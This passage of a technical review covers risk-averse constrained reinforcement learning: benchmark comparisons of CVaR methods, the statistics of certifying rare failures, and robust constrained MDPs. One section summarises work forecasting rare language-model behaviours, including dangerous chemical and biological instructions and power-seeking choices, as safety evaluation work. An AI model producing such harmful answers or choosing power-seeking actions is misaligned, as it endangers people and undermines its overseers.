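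Results in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* suggest that navigation isn't the obstacle. McCarthy and colleagues used versions of PointGoal1 and PointButton1 with 400 steps per episode (each longer than before) and a limit of 10, which again allows 2.5% of steps to be unsafe. They trained agents with ten seeds for 5 million steps and tested each agent for 100 episodes. Their method, ORAC, adds optimistic exploration to WCSAC. Here both methods limit CVaR over the worst quarter of outcomes.

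| Task | Method | Return | Average cost | Worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 35.1 | 15.5 | 31.0 |
| PointGoal1 | WCSAC | 32.1 | 3.9 | 10.6 |
| PointGoal1 | ORAC | 32.8 | 3.9 | 10.0 |
| PointButton1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 14.6 | 19.7 | 36.1 |
| PointButton1 | WCSAC | 10.1 | 4.7 | 11.4 |
| PointButton1 | ORAC | 11.2 | 4.7 | 12.7 |

On PointGoal1, ORAC brought the tail cost down to the limit of 10 and kept 93% of SAC-Lagrangian's return. On PointButton1, it came close to the limit and kept 77%. This test is easier than Tetteh and Fleming's because it averages the worst quarter instead of the worst tenth. When the worst quarter averages 10, the worst tenth can average up to 25. Results also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.9 for ORAC on PointGoal1, so some of the ten agents were probably over the limit. Even so, ORAC's 7% loss of return on PointGoal1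 is far smaller than the collapse Tetteh and Fleming saw.

In *SteinGate*, Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained agents on the standard tasks for 10 million steps with six seeds. Their algorithm switches to reducing cost alone whenever recent episode costs differ too much from a reference distribution. They report the share of episodes within the cost limit of 25 during the last fifth of training, and the average return of those episodes.

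| Method | PointGoal1: share within limit | PointGoal1: return | PointCircle1: share within limit | PointCircle1: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 26% | 19.2 | 78% | 47.2 |
| Sauté RL | 56% | 14.3 | 99% | 41.3 |
| Simmer | 86% | 12.3 | 92% | 40.8 |
| EVO | 99% | 3.7 | 99% | 44.3 |
| SteinGate | 99% | 9.8 | 99% | 46.2 |

On PointCircle1, the circling task, SteinGate made violations rare with almost no loss of return. On PointGoal1, its safe episodes had half the return of CPO's. These two navigation tasks therefore differ in the same way as Tetteh and Fleming's running and navigation tasks.

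But the algorithm counts every cost above 25 as the same violation, much like a chance constraint, and the reported share doesn't measure how large the violations are. If SteinGate's remaining 1.3% of episodes on PointGoal1 each cost 1,000, they alone would bring the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes to 130.

The low return for EVO, which models the largest costs with extreme value theory, conflicts with its developers' results. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports zero violations during training and high returns. Chemingui and colleagues used the developers' public code, so differences in tasks or settings may explain the gap.

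An agent can miss a safe, rewarding policy because it explores too little. McCarthy and colleagues built a maze with a short path and a long one. The short path normally costs 2 but costs 20 when a guard is present, and the long path always costs 4. With a limit of 5 on the CVaR for α = 0.05, the agent should take the long path. When the guard appeared in 10% of episodes, WCSAC learned to take the long path in three of ten training runs, and ORAC did in eight. McCarthy and colleagues suggest that WCSAC overestimated the long path's cost and therefore stopped exploring it. Such an agent can end up taking neither path and earning very little, so its results look the same as those from a task where no policy can control the tail.

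### What other tests of tail-aware methods measured

Many papers on tail-aware methods don't report the tail of complete episodes. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) does, but from only 20 episodes per policy.

| Work | What it reports about cost |
|---|---|
| Tetteh and Fleming | Mean, and average of the worst 10 of 100 episodes |
| McCarthy and colleagues | Mean, and average of the worst half and quarter of 100 episodes |
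| Hou and colleagues | Mean, and the worst of 20 episodes |
| Kim and Oh | Mean, and a CVaR calculated from the mean and variance |
| Chemingui and colleagues | Share of episodes within the limit |
| Keswani and colleagues | Mean only |
| *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* | Mean, collisions and verified safety margins |

Kim and Oh tested TRC, their trust-region method, on Safety Gym's goal task, using CVaR to limit unsafe steps to 2.5% in the worst eighth of episodes. With the simplest robot, TRC's agents were unsafe for 0.3% of steps on average and 1.7% in the worst eighth, as estimated with the Gaussian formula. CPO's figures were 2.0% and 5.8%.

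The formula isn't reliable here, because it gives WCSAC a worst eighth of 16.7% when its average of 1.6% means the worst eighth can't exceed about 13%. TRC's result is more reliable because its average is so low that the worst eighth can't be much above 2.4%, whatever the distribution. The performance score also divides the return by one plus the number of violations, so TRC's lead over CPO, 12.9 to 8.3, partly counts safety a second time.

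Each policy also ran for ten episodes on a real wheeled robot. TRC never hit an obstacle and had a return of 12.5. CPO hit an obstacle in four of its ten episodes and had a return of 3.2. WCSAC had no collisions either, but its return was −0.6.

Hou and colleagues compared seven methods on five tasks with five seeds each, for a total of 175 runs. Their method penalises actions for which the estimates of five cost critics differ, and they caution that this difference does not measure tail risk. In 18 runs, the final policy met the cost limit on average but exceeded it in the worst episode.

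They replaced the usual costs with a small cost for large actions and an occasional spike, and this changed which tasks were hard. On the goal task, a version of PPO that gives extra weight to the worst episodes had a return of 17.1, against 18.8 for PPO-Lagrangian, and cut the worst episode's cost per step from 2.0 to 0.05. On Ant, it cut the cost from 0.54 to 0.07 but had a return of only 910, against 3,943. Tetteh and Fleming, by contrast, found Ant easy and navigation hard. Running incurs a cost when large actions do, so whether an agent can control its tail without losing much return seems to depend on what the cost measures as well as on the task.

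Keswani and colleagues' method, SL-SAC, had an average cost within the limit of 25 on all ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Because costs are never negative, the worst tenth of episodes can average at most ten times the overall average. On HalfCheetah, Humanoid and Swimmer the overall average was at most 2.4, so the worst tenth was within the limit too. On PointGoal1 it was 16.9, so the worst tenth could have averaged as much as 169. In a driving simulator with a much stricter limit of 0.1, every method they tested exceeded the limit even on average.

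In the robot navigation study, a CVaR constraint alone did not guarantee a safer agent. The study's own CVaR method crashed in 1.7% of test runs, but two other CVaR methods, WCSAC and CVaR-CPO, crashed in 12% and 24%. RCPO, which limits only expected cost, crashed in 4% and had the lowest average cost of all the methods.

### Why WCSAC's results differ so much

Yang and colleagues, who introduced WCSAC, reported that it controlled risk better than methods based on expected cost. Results from later tests vary widely. On the simple robot's goal task, WCSAC earned nearly as much return as SAC-Lagrangian in tests by McCarthy and colleagues, about a third as much in tests by Keswani and colleagues, and none in tests by Hou and colleagues. On Ant, with the same limit of 25, Keswani and colleagues measured a return of 2,846, while Tetteh and Fleming measured −683.

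These researchers tested slightly different versions of WCSAC. Tetteh and Fleming used a Gaussian critic and fixed the multiplier at 5 for every task, although the original method adjusts it. For their own method, OQ-SAC, they chose a multiplier of 20 to 30 for each running task. WCSAC's worst-tenth result of 180 on Hopper, compared with 1.0 for OQ-SAC, may therefore reflect the weaker penalty more than the critic. Keswani and colleagues used a quantile critic, and McCarthy and colleagues changed how the algorithm approximates CVaR because the original version can fail to meet its limit in complex tasks.

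## How well can rare, very costly outcomes be estimated from finite data?

Tetteh and Fleming tested each policy for 100 episodes. If a policy has a catastrophe in an average of one episode out of 1,000, 100 episodes will contain none about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905), and the policy will look as safe as one that never fails.

### What a clean record proves

If a policy completes n independent episodes without violating its threshold, a 95% upper bound on its probability of violation is about 3/n. A policy with violation probability p completes all n episodes without a violation with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule of three to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, as long as n is above 30. The bound is 3% after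 100 clean episodes and 0.3% after 1,000. With one violation in n episodes, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and with two it rises to about 6.3/n.

The bound applies to the probability of a violation, not to the number of future violations. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) corrects this confusion. If the probability p is 3/n, the next n episodes contain more than three violations about 35% of the time.

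Counting violations is enough to check many chance constraints. With δ = 0.05, 59 episodes without a violation show with 95% confidence that the constraint holds, as do 100 episodes with at most one. Rare catastrophes require far more episodes. Under its CVaR limit, with the kerb route closed, the courier has an accident costing 1,000 about once in 3,900 episodes. Showing with the same confidence that accidents are no more common than this takes about 11,700 episodes without one. A courier whose true rate is exactly one in 3,900 would pass this test only 5% of the time. To have an even chance of passing, a courier would need a true rate of about one in 17,000.

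Testing for rare failures can take more episodes than training. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling, using fewer than 300,000 episodes. The typical agent fell once in 110,000 episodes, so a tester would need about 330,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall.

### Why averages need more data than counts

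Unlike a count of violations, an average cost depends on how bad each violation is. Suppose a policy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a cost of x in each episode and no cost otherwise. About 90% of the time, 1,000 test episodes will include no cost. The policy's average cost per episode is 1 if x is 10,000 and a million if x is ten billion, but a test in which no cost occurs gives the same data in both cases.

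Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved a general version of this in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*. Without some restriction on the distribution, no method that always gives a finite interval for the mean can guarantee any level of confidence, however large the sample. Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, applies the theorem to upper bounds on nonnegative quantities, which include episode costs.

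The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed data, has the same problem. Romano and Wolf (2000) point out in *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency* that if every observation is zero, every resample is zero too, so the bootstrap gives a mean of exactly zero with no uncertainty. They avoid this by assuming a known minimum and maximum.

If the maximum cost of an episode is known, the rule of three can also bound the average cost. If no episode can cost more than 1,000, the average is at most 1,000 times the probability that an episode has any cost. To guarantee an average of at most 25, that probability must be at most 2.5%. To guarantee a CVaR of at most 25 with α = 0.05, it must be at most 0.125%. The table gives the number of test episodes, all with zero cost, needed to show with 95% confidence that a policy meets a limit of d = 25.

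| Highest possible episode cost | Chance, δ = 0.05 | Expected cost | CVaR, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 59 | 119 | about 2,400 |
| 10,000 | 59 | about 1,200 | about 24,000 |
| Unknown | 59 | No number is enough | No number is enough |

In Safety Gym, then, 100 episodes without a single unsafe step still leave room for an average cost of 29.5.

### The error in a CVaR estimate

When a test record contains some costs, as most do, the designer has to estimate the CVaR from the worst of them. With α = 0.01 and 100 episodes, the estimate is the cost of the worst episode.

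The estimate also tends to be too low. The courier's shortcut costs 1,000 on one trip in 40, so its CVaR for α = 0.05 is 500. In a test of 20 trips, the estimate is the cost of the worst trip, which is 1,000 if there was an accident and zero otherwise. Over many such tests, the estimate averages about 397.

The same shortage of tail episodes affects training. With α = 0.01 and a batch of 100 episodes, the tail part of each update in Chow and colleagues' algorithm typically depends on one episode, weighted by a factor of 100.

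In 2019, Thomas and Learned-Miller derived an upper bound that shows how far off an estimate can be. Here, b is the highest possible cost and the confidence level is 95%.

1. Sort the n observed costs.
2. Compute ε = √(ln 20/(2n)). With 95% confidence, the sample overstates the share of episodes below any given cost by at most ε.
3. Assume the worst: remove the cheapest share ε of the sample and replace it with episodes that cost b.
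4. Average the worst share α of the result. If A is the average of the sample's own worst share α − ε, this gives

CVaR_α(C) ≤ [εb + (α − ε)A]/α

If ε is at least α, the bound is b. The original paper stated that the bound did not depend on the maximum cost, but *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* (Thomas, 2020) retracts this claim.

Suppose α = 0.1 and b = 1,000. With 100 episodes, ε is 0.122, which is larger than α, so the bound is 1,000 whatever the episodes cost. With 10,000 episodes, ε is 0.0122. If the worst tenth of these episodes cost 20 each, the CVaR estimate is 20 and the upper bound is 140, of which 122 comes from the imagined episodes at the maximum cost.

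*Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) still describes this bound as the state of the art and derives it as a special case of a broader method. But the bound is looser than necessary when the tail is thin. The error in an older bound by Brown grows with 1/√α instead of 1/α, though Thomas notes that Brown's bound requires a continuous cost distribution. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) gives a bound whose error depends on αn, the number of episodes in the tail, and shrinks when the CVaR is small. With the same 10,000 episodes, a policy whose true CVaR is 25 or more produces an estimate of at least 9 about 95% of the time. An estimate below 9 is therefore good evidence that the policy meets a CVaR limit of 25, but an estimate of 20 isn't.

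If the cost has no known maximum, the designer has to assume something else about its tail. Bhat and Prashanth (2019) make such an assumption in *Concentration of risk measures* to bound the error for unbounded costs. The sample can't confirm the assumption, for the same reason that it can't bound the mean.

### The policy that looks safest

All of these bounds assume that the designer fixed the policy before seeing the test data. Suppose 50 candidate policies each exceed the cost threshold in 3% of episodes. The designer tests each one for 100 episodes and keeps the one with the fewest violations. Each policy has about a 5% chance of completing its test without a violation, but the chance that at least one of the 50 does so is 91%. The designer would then report an upper bound just under 3%, which is below the true violation rate of every candidate.

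Training searches much more thoroughly than picking from 50 does. An algorithm that lowers an estimated tail cost moves the policy towards behaviour whose tail cost is underestimated, such as actions whose danger a critic underestimates or routes that happened to go well in the last batch. The estimate used in training is therefore the least trustworthy evidence about the finished policy.

The standard remedy is to freeze the policy and test it on fresh episodes, after which the 3/n bound applies again. Lu and Yi do this for each policy accepted by their method for learning from sampled trajectories. Their tabular method, which has its own sample bound, doesn't need this test. Some methods for fine-tuning language models also end with a high-confidence test on held-out data.

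Once the designer uses a test result to retrain the policy, the same data can't serve as an independent test of the new policy. Repeated testing is a problem even with new episodes each time. If 20 policies each have a 5% chance of wrongly passing, at least one will pass 64% of the time. The designer can keep the overall chance of a wrong pass to at most 5% by dividing that 5% equally among the planned attempts. With 50 attempts, this raises the upper bound on the failure probability, after n episodes with no failures, from about 3/n to about 6.9/n.

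Sometimes the tests are too short even to rank the candidates. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in training. After 500,000 random test episodes, 36 of the 50 had never fallen, so the tests couldn't rank those 36. The latest version wasn't reliably the safest, because robustness went up and down during training.

### Testing where failure is likely

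Importance sampling runs more tests in dangerous situations and then corrects for the oversampling. Suppose one layout in 100 looks dangerous, and a robot fails in 1% of dangerous layouts and nowhere else. Its overall failure probability is one in 10,000, so 10,000 random episodes contain one failure on average. If the tester instead uses dangerous layouts for half of the 10,000 episodes, there are about 50 failures. Dangerous layouts are 50 times as common in the test as in reality, so each failure counts as 1/50. The estimate is again one in 10,000, but with far less noise.

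The tester needs to know which situations are dangerous. Uesato and colleagues learned this from earlier versions of the same agent, which fail more often:

1. During training, they recorded each episode's starting condition, how far training had progressed and whether the agent failed.
2. They trained a network f to predict the probability of failure from a starting condition x.
3. They drew random starting conditions and ran the final agent from each with probability √f(x), which gives the least noisy estimate if f is accurate.
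4. They weighted each failure by 1/√f(x) and multiplied the average by the mean of √f over many random starting conditions. Computing that mean needs no further episodes with the agent.

The same predictor can also guide a search for failures. For the humanoid, each round of the search draws 10,000 random starting poses and runs the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk. This repeats until the agent falls. The other test used a racing simulator, where hitting a wall counts as a failure. The figures for finding a first failure are medians over five agents.

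| Episodes needed | Racing car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| First failure, random tests | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| First failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
| Failure probability within a factor of 3, random tests | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Failure probability within a factor of 3, importance sampling | 750 | 15,000 |

For the humanoid, training the predictor took 70 minutes, and finding a failure then took 6 minutes instead of 77 hours. A simpler search, which retried the starting poses that had led to falls in training, typically needed about 10,000 episodes to find a failure and found none for one agent.

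Both methods require a simulator or test track where the tester can choose the starting conditions, and both assume that the final agent's failures are related to its predecessors' failures. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is insufficient if the failures look nothing alike. In the robot example, if the robot also fails in one ordinary layout out of 10,000, its true failure rate doubles. The 5,000 tests in ordinary layouts miss these extra failures about 61% of the time, and the estimate then looks precise but is half the true value. As a safeguard, Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests in parallel and relying on those if they produce several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it doesn't help with failures too rare for random tests to find.

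Search also finds examples of failure but doesn't estimate its probability. If it finds none, the agent may be safe, or the predictor may be directing the search to the wrong place. Developers can retrain the agent on the failures it finds, but the same search is then a poor test of the retrained agent.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Extreme value theory estimates the probability of costs larger than any in the sample. Under fairly general conditions, the amounts by which costs exceed a high threshold u follow approximately one family of curves:

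P(C > x) ≈ p_u [1 + ξ(x − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ)

Here p_u is the share of episodes above the threshold u, σ sets the scale of the excesses and ξ sets how heavy the tail is. When ξ is zero, the curve is an exponential. The tester picks u, fits ξ and σ to the excesses and uses the fitted curve to estimate the probability of exceeding a larger x.

Suppose 50 out of 1,000 episodes cost more than 100, exceeding 100 by an average of 50, and costs have no cap. Three values of ξ fit that average equally well but give very different forecasts.

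| ξ | Forecast frequency of episodes costing over 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1.3 billion |
| 0.25 | 1 in 48,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 7,200 |

With 50 excesses, the standard error of the estimate of ξ is roughly 0.14 to 0.21, so an estimate of 0.25 doesn't rule out the other two values. A higher threshold makes the formula more accurate but leaves fewer excesses to fit.

The method needs data on near misses that arise from the same process as the catastrophe. If a robot's moderate costs come from brushing against hazards and its largest ones from brake failure, a curve fitted to the moderate costs describes only the contact with hazards. The courier's shortcut has no near misses, because each trip costs either nothing or 1,000.

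### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

A language model chooses its words at random, so even when every answer is harmless, a tester can measure how likely a harmful one was and treat that probability as a kind of near miss. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these probabilities in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict what will happen over many more queries than they test.

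For each test query, they measure the probability p that the model shows the unwanted behaviour, either by calculating the probability of a specific harmful answer or by sampling many answers. They convert p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. According to extreme value theory, if you plot the logarithm of the share of queries that score above a given value against that value, the plot should be a falling straight line at high enough values. They fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it. With 1,000 queries, for example, they can estimate the highest p among 100,000.

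The main test used queries that asked Claude models for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The method used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases, and it was too low in 34%. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low in 72% of cases.

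The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts were much more accurate where the probabilities were higher. For example, when a model given various instructions chose between a power-seeking action and a harmless one, forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average.

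Even if each query has only a tiny p, a large deployment can be almost certain to produce a harmful answer somewhere, and Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk too. But they forecast only whether a behaviour occurs, so a designer with a CVaR limit would still need to know how much harm each occurrence causes. They also tested their forecasts on at most 1,000 times as many queries as they sampled, while a deployed model may answer billions.

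### When the cause is absent from the data

Unlike these faster methods, the rule of three doesn't require the tester to know what causes a failure, as long as the test episodes come from the same distribution as real use. Importance sampling, search and extrapolation need fewer episodes because they assume that unknown failures resemble known ones.

None of them covers a cause that can't occur in the tests. Suppose that a share s of real trips takes place on ice and that all of the tests took place in summer. After n clean tests, the upper bound on the failure probability over all trips is

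s + (1 − s) × 3/n

With s = 1% and 11,700 clean runs, this is 1.03%, and a million more runs wouldn't bring it below 1%. A fault shared by all the tests has a similar effect. If all the runs use one robot with a good sensor, they provide little evidence about robots with bad sensors. For language models, Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries have the same distribution, and they warn that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

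A physical limit on damage helps with unforeseen causes of accidents because it works whatever the cause. In the courier example, suppose an unforeseen cause makes 1% of trips end in disaster. If a disaster can cost up to 1,000, these trips can add as much as 10 to the average cost and 200 to the CVaR at α = 0.05. If a lower top speed keeps the cost of every accident below 100, even on ice, they can add at most 1 to the average and 20 to the CVaR.

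## Do the constraints still hold when the world differs from the model?

A courier robot that learned its routes in summer may have more accidents in winter. Its policy has no margin for them, because an optimal policy usually uses its whole limit and training tends to produce policies that do the same. If accidents and scrapes all become twice as likely, then with d = 25 and δ = α = 0.05, the policy that was optimal under each constraint before the change violates that constraint.

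| Constraint | Best policy in the model | In the model | After the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-cost | Shortcut | Average cost 25 | 50 |
| Chance | Reckless | Probability of violation 5% | 10% |
| CVaR | Steady, with 12.5% kerb | CVaR 25 | 30 |

A stricter training limit can rule out routes that would still meet the original one. To keep the average cost within 25 even if costs double, the designer would have to train with d = 12.5, and no route has an average cost that low. But the steady route always costs 20, however many accidents happen on the shortcut, so a better remedy would add caution only where the model is uncertain.

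### Planning for a set of worlds

A robust CMDP replaces the single world model with an uncertainty set U, and the policy must satisfy its constraint in every world in the set:

maximise min_{P∈U} J_R(π, P)
subject to max_{P∈U} J_C(π, P) ≤ d

Here J_R(π, P) and J_C(π, P) are the average return and average cost of policy π when P gives the transition probabilities.

Suppose only the shortcut's accident rate is uncertain, and it lies between 1% and 5%. The shortcut's worst-case average cost is then 50. The best robust policy takes the shortcut on 10.7% of trips and the kerb route on the rest, for an average reward of 8.21 instead of 10. If the accident rate turns out to be 2.5% after all, the average cost is 22.3, and the courier has given up nearly a fifth of its reward unnecessarily. If the rate exceeds 5%, the policy breaks the limit again, because its average cost is already at the limit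 when the rate is 5%.

The shape of the set determines how hard the problem is. If the set is unrestricted, even computing the worst-case cost of one given policy is NP-hard, as Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*. The usual restriction is rectangularity. In an (s, a)-rectangular set, each state-action pair has its own collection of possible next-state distributions, and any choice for one pair can occur with any choice for another. An s-rectangular set is less strict because the choices for different actions in the same state can depend on each other, but the choices for different states are still independent.

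For each pair, the designer usually starts from an estimated distribution p₀ and adds everything close to it. "Close" can mean several things.

| Type of set | What it contains | Can it add next states that p₀ rules out? |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | (1 − R)p₀ + Rq, for any distribution q | Yes |
| Norm ball | Distributions p₀ + u, where the entries of u sum to zero and its norm is at most β | Yes |
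| Kullback–Leibler (KL) ball | Distributions whose KL divergence from p₀ is at most a constant | No |

A contamination set with R = 0.01 means that in one step out of 100, anything may happen next. The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. It is infinite if the first distribution includes an outcome that the second rules out, so a KL ball can only change the probabilities of known outcomes.

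Other sets restrict only the mean and covariance. Xia, Liu and Chen (2023), in *A dynamical neural network approach for distributionally robust chance constrained Markov decision process*, use such a set for chance constraints when the transitions are known but the rewards are uncertain. If the mean is known exactly and the covariance has a known upper bound, a 95% guarantee needs a margin of about 4.4 standard deviations, compared with 1.6 for a normal distribution. Tangri and Calliess get the same 4.4 margin from Cantelli's inequality.

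### The robust Bellman update

Rectangularity makes the worst case easy to compute for a given policy. Suppose a robot is either on clear floor, which costs nothing, or in a hazard, which costs 1 per step. The designer estimates that the robot enters a hazard with probability 0.1 at each step on clear floor and leaves one with probability 0.5. Either estimate could be off by 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the worst-case costs V from the two states satisfy

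V(clear) = 0.9 × [0.8 V(clear) + 0.2 V(hazard)]
V(hazard) = 1 + 0.9 × [0.4 V(clear) + 0.6 V(hazard)]

In each line, the worst-case distribution gives the hazard as much probability as the set allows, because V(hazard) is the larger of the two values. To solve the equations, the designer starts with zeros and repeatedly substitutes the current values into the right-hand sides.

| Updates | V(clear) | V(hazard) |
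|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 1.54 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 1.90 |
| Limit | 2.81 | 4.38 |

With the designer's estimates, V(clear) would be 1.41, so two errors of 0.1 double the cost. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explains why this works. We can treat the transition probabilities as moves by an adversary who wants the policy to do badly. In a rectangular set, the adversary can choose separately in each state, just as an agent does in an ordinary Markov decision process, so dynamic programming finds the adversary's best strategy. Each update multiplies the largest error in V by at most γ, which here leaves at most about 0.5% of the initial error after 50 updates.

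The separate choices can also make the result too pessimistic. Suppose both errors come from how slippery the floor is, and a slippery floor makes the robot more likely to slide both into a hazard and out of it. The probabilities of entering and leaving then rise together, to at most 0.2 and 0.6, and the true worst case is 2.20. The rectangular set gives 2.81 because it combines the entry probability of a slippery floor with the exit probability of a dry one.

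### Why the Lagrangian method can fail

For a fixed λ, an ordinary CMDP turns into an ordinary Markov decision process in which the reward at each step is r − λc. The duality gap is also zero. In the robust version, the Lagrangian is

min_{P∈U} J_R(π, P) − λ(max_{P∈U} J_C(π, P) − d)

and the two worst cases may come from different worlds. The world with the lowest reward might have long queues at the depot, while the world with the highest cost has icy roads. No single world then has this difference as its return, so the designer can't merge reward and cost into one number per step.

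*Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can trap a learning algorithm. In an example with only two possible worlds, a policy change that helps the objective in one world hurts the constraint in the other. The two gradients cancel, so the algorithm stops at a policy that is clearly not the best. This can happen even when λ has its optimal value.

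A second problem is that the duality gap may no longer be zero. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, published in August 2025, proves this with a two-room example. A robot earns a reward of 1 for each step in room A. It must also spend a minimum amount of time in room B, so the constraint is a lower bound instead of an upper bound. In room A, the robot can stay or try to leave. An attempt to leave fails with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. From room B, the robot always returns to A on the next step. The discount factor is 0.5.

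Reward is lowest in the world where attempts to leave room A usually succeed, because the robot then spends less time there, whereas the constraint is hardest to meet in the world where attempts usually fail. The paper reports a gap of 21/22, but this assumes a required discounted time of 1 in room B, which no policy can reach. Even a robot that always tries to leave is guaranteed only 2/9.

With a requirement of 1/9, the gap is much smaller, about 0.03. A robot that chooses afresh at each step must try to leave 47% of the time to meet the requirement in the world where attempts usually fail. Its worst-case return is then 1.70, compared with the Lagrangian bound of 1.727.

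The gap disappears if the robot tosses a coin once per episode to decide whether to always try to leave or never try. The robot then meets the requirement exactly and earns 1.727 in the worst case. In an ordinary CMDP, a memoryless policy could do just as well, because one exists with the same occupancy measure as the coin toss. Here, a memoryless policy would have to try to leave 42% of the time in one world and 47% in the other, and the robot doesn't know which world it is in. The 2025 paper mentions a 2024 proof by Zhang and colleagues that the gap is zero when the agent picks a deterministic policy at random at the start, but sets it aside because the usual definition of the problem doesn't allow that choice.

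### Algorithms without a multiplier

Early methods kept the Lagrangian approach. According to the same 2025 paper, Russel and Petrik (2020) used an ordinary policy gradient but replaced each value with its worst case. Wang, Miao and Zou objected in 2022 that the worst-case world changes with the policy, so these updates weren't true gradients. Their method corrected this but assumed that the duality gap is zero.

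The algorithm in the 2025 paper, RRPO, avoids adding reward and cost together. It keeps a target for the reward and repeats these steps:

1. Estimate the policy's worst-case reward and its worst-case value for each constraint.
2. If the policy violates a constraint by more than a tolerance, change the policy to improve that constraint alone.
3. Otherwise, if the reward is below the target by more than the tolerance, change the policy to improve the reward alone.
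4. Otherwise, store the policy and make its reward the new target.

After T updates, the loss of return relative to the best acceptable policy and the remaining violation are both at most of order 1/√T + c. Here c is the largest total variation distance between the next-state distributions of any two worlds in the set, which is the most that the probability of an event can differ between them. For the robot on the slippery floor, c is 0.2. More training reduces only the first term, so the guarantee is weakest when the uncertainty is largest. The first version of the paper omitted c, and the authors added it after reviewers found an error in the proof. They also concede that an algorithm trained only on the estimated world should have a bound of the same form, so the theorem doesn't show that RRPO is better than an algorithm that ignores the uncertainty.

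The experiments are better evidence for RRPO. In a small grid world, the robot trained on firm ground and then had to cross the same grid with slippery ground. RRPO learned a long, safe path, while CRPO, a similar algorithm without worst-case estimates, learned the short path beside the obstacles. In a task where a car must climb a hill without speeding, the test raised gravity by 20%, and RRPO's agent had much lower costs than CRPO's. These two tests show the value of worst-case estimates, but only the third, a simulated runner with a limit on energy use, compares RRPO with a robust Lagrangian method. RRPO earned more reward within the limit.

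The 2024 paper by Kitamura and colleagues also uses a target, but finds it by bisection. For each target, the algorithm looks for a policy that meets the target and every limit in the worst case. Each update follows the gradient of the requirement the policy misses by the most, so gradients can't cancel each other out. If the algorithm finds such a policy, it tries a harder target; otherwise, it tries an easier one. In tests on small random problems with five constraints, this method quickly found policies within the limits, while a Lagrangian method found none when the uncertainty set was a KL ball.

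The paper originally included a guarantee of a nearly optimal policy, but an erratum has since withdrawn it. Kitamura and colleagues (2026) give an example with two worlds and three states in which the best policy has a worst-case cost of at most 0.1. Gradient steps that start from another policy, whose worst-case cost is 0.505, stay near that policy because every small change to it raises the worst-case cost.

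Better algorithms can't remove the difficulty entirely. With a single constraint and a rectangular set, the robust Bellman approach can find the lowest possible worst-case cost, which shows whether any policy meets the limit. With several constraints, Kitamura and colleagues prove that deciding whether any policy meets all the limits is NP-hard. Each constraint may have a different worst case, and the policy has to satisfy them all.

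An alternative is to write out the whole problem for a general-purpose solver. In *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models*, Varagapriya (2025) treats each transition probability as its observed value plus an error. Linear limits and ellipsoids restrict the errors in each state, so errors for different actions in the same state can be related. For a fixed policy, finding the worst errors is a convex problem, and replacing it with its dual leaves a single minimisation over policies. This duality applies to the search for the worst errors, so the gap in the Lagrangian doesn't matter. But the final problem contains products of unknowns, so it is no longer convex. Varagapriya solved the test problem, about when to replace a machine, under a time limit. The method is also limited to policies without memory. Varagapriya accepts that this loses some performance, as it does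 for the robot with two rooms.

### CVaR as a worst case

A CVaR constraint already contains some robustness. Suppose that an adversary may change the probability of every outcome, as long as no outcome becomes more than 1/α times as likely as before. To raise the average cost as much as possible, the adversary multiplies the probabilities of the worst outcomes by 1/α until they add up to one. This happens when the adversary has used exactly the worst share α of the original distribution. The result is the average of that share, so

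CVaR_α(C) = max E_Q[C] over all distributions Q with Q(ω) ≤ P(ω)/α for every outcome ω

For the ten equally likely episodes from the beginning, with α = 0.2, the adversary can raise an episode's probability to at most 50%. It puts 50% on the episode with cost 150 and 50% on an episode with cost 40, so the expected cost is 95, which equals the CVaR.

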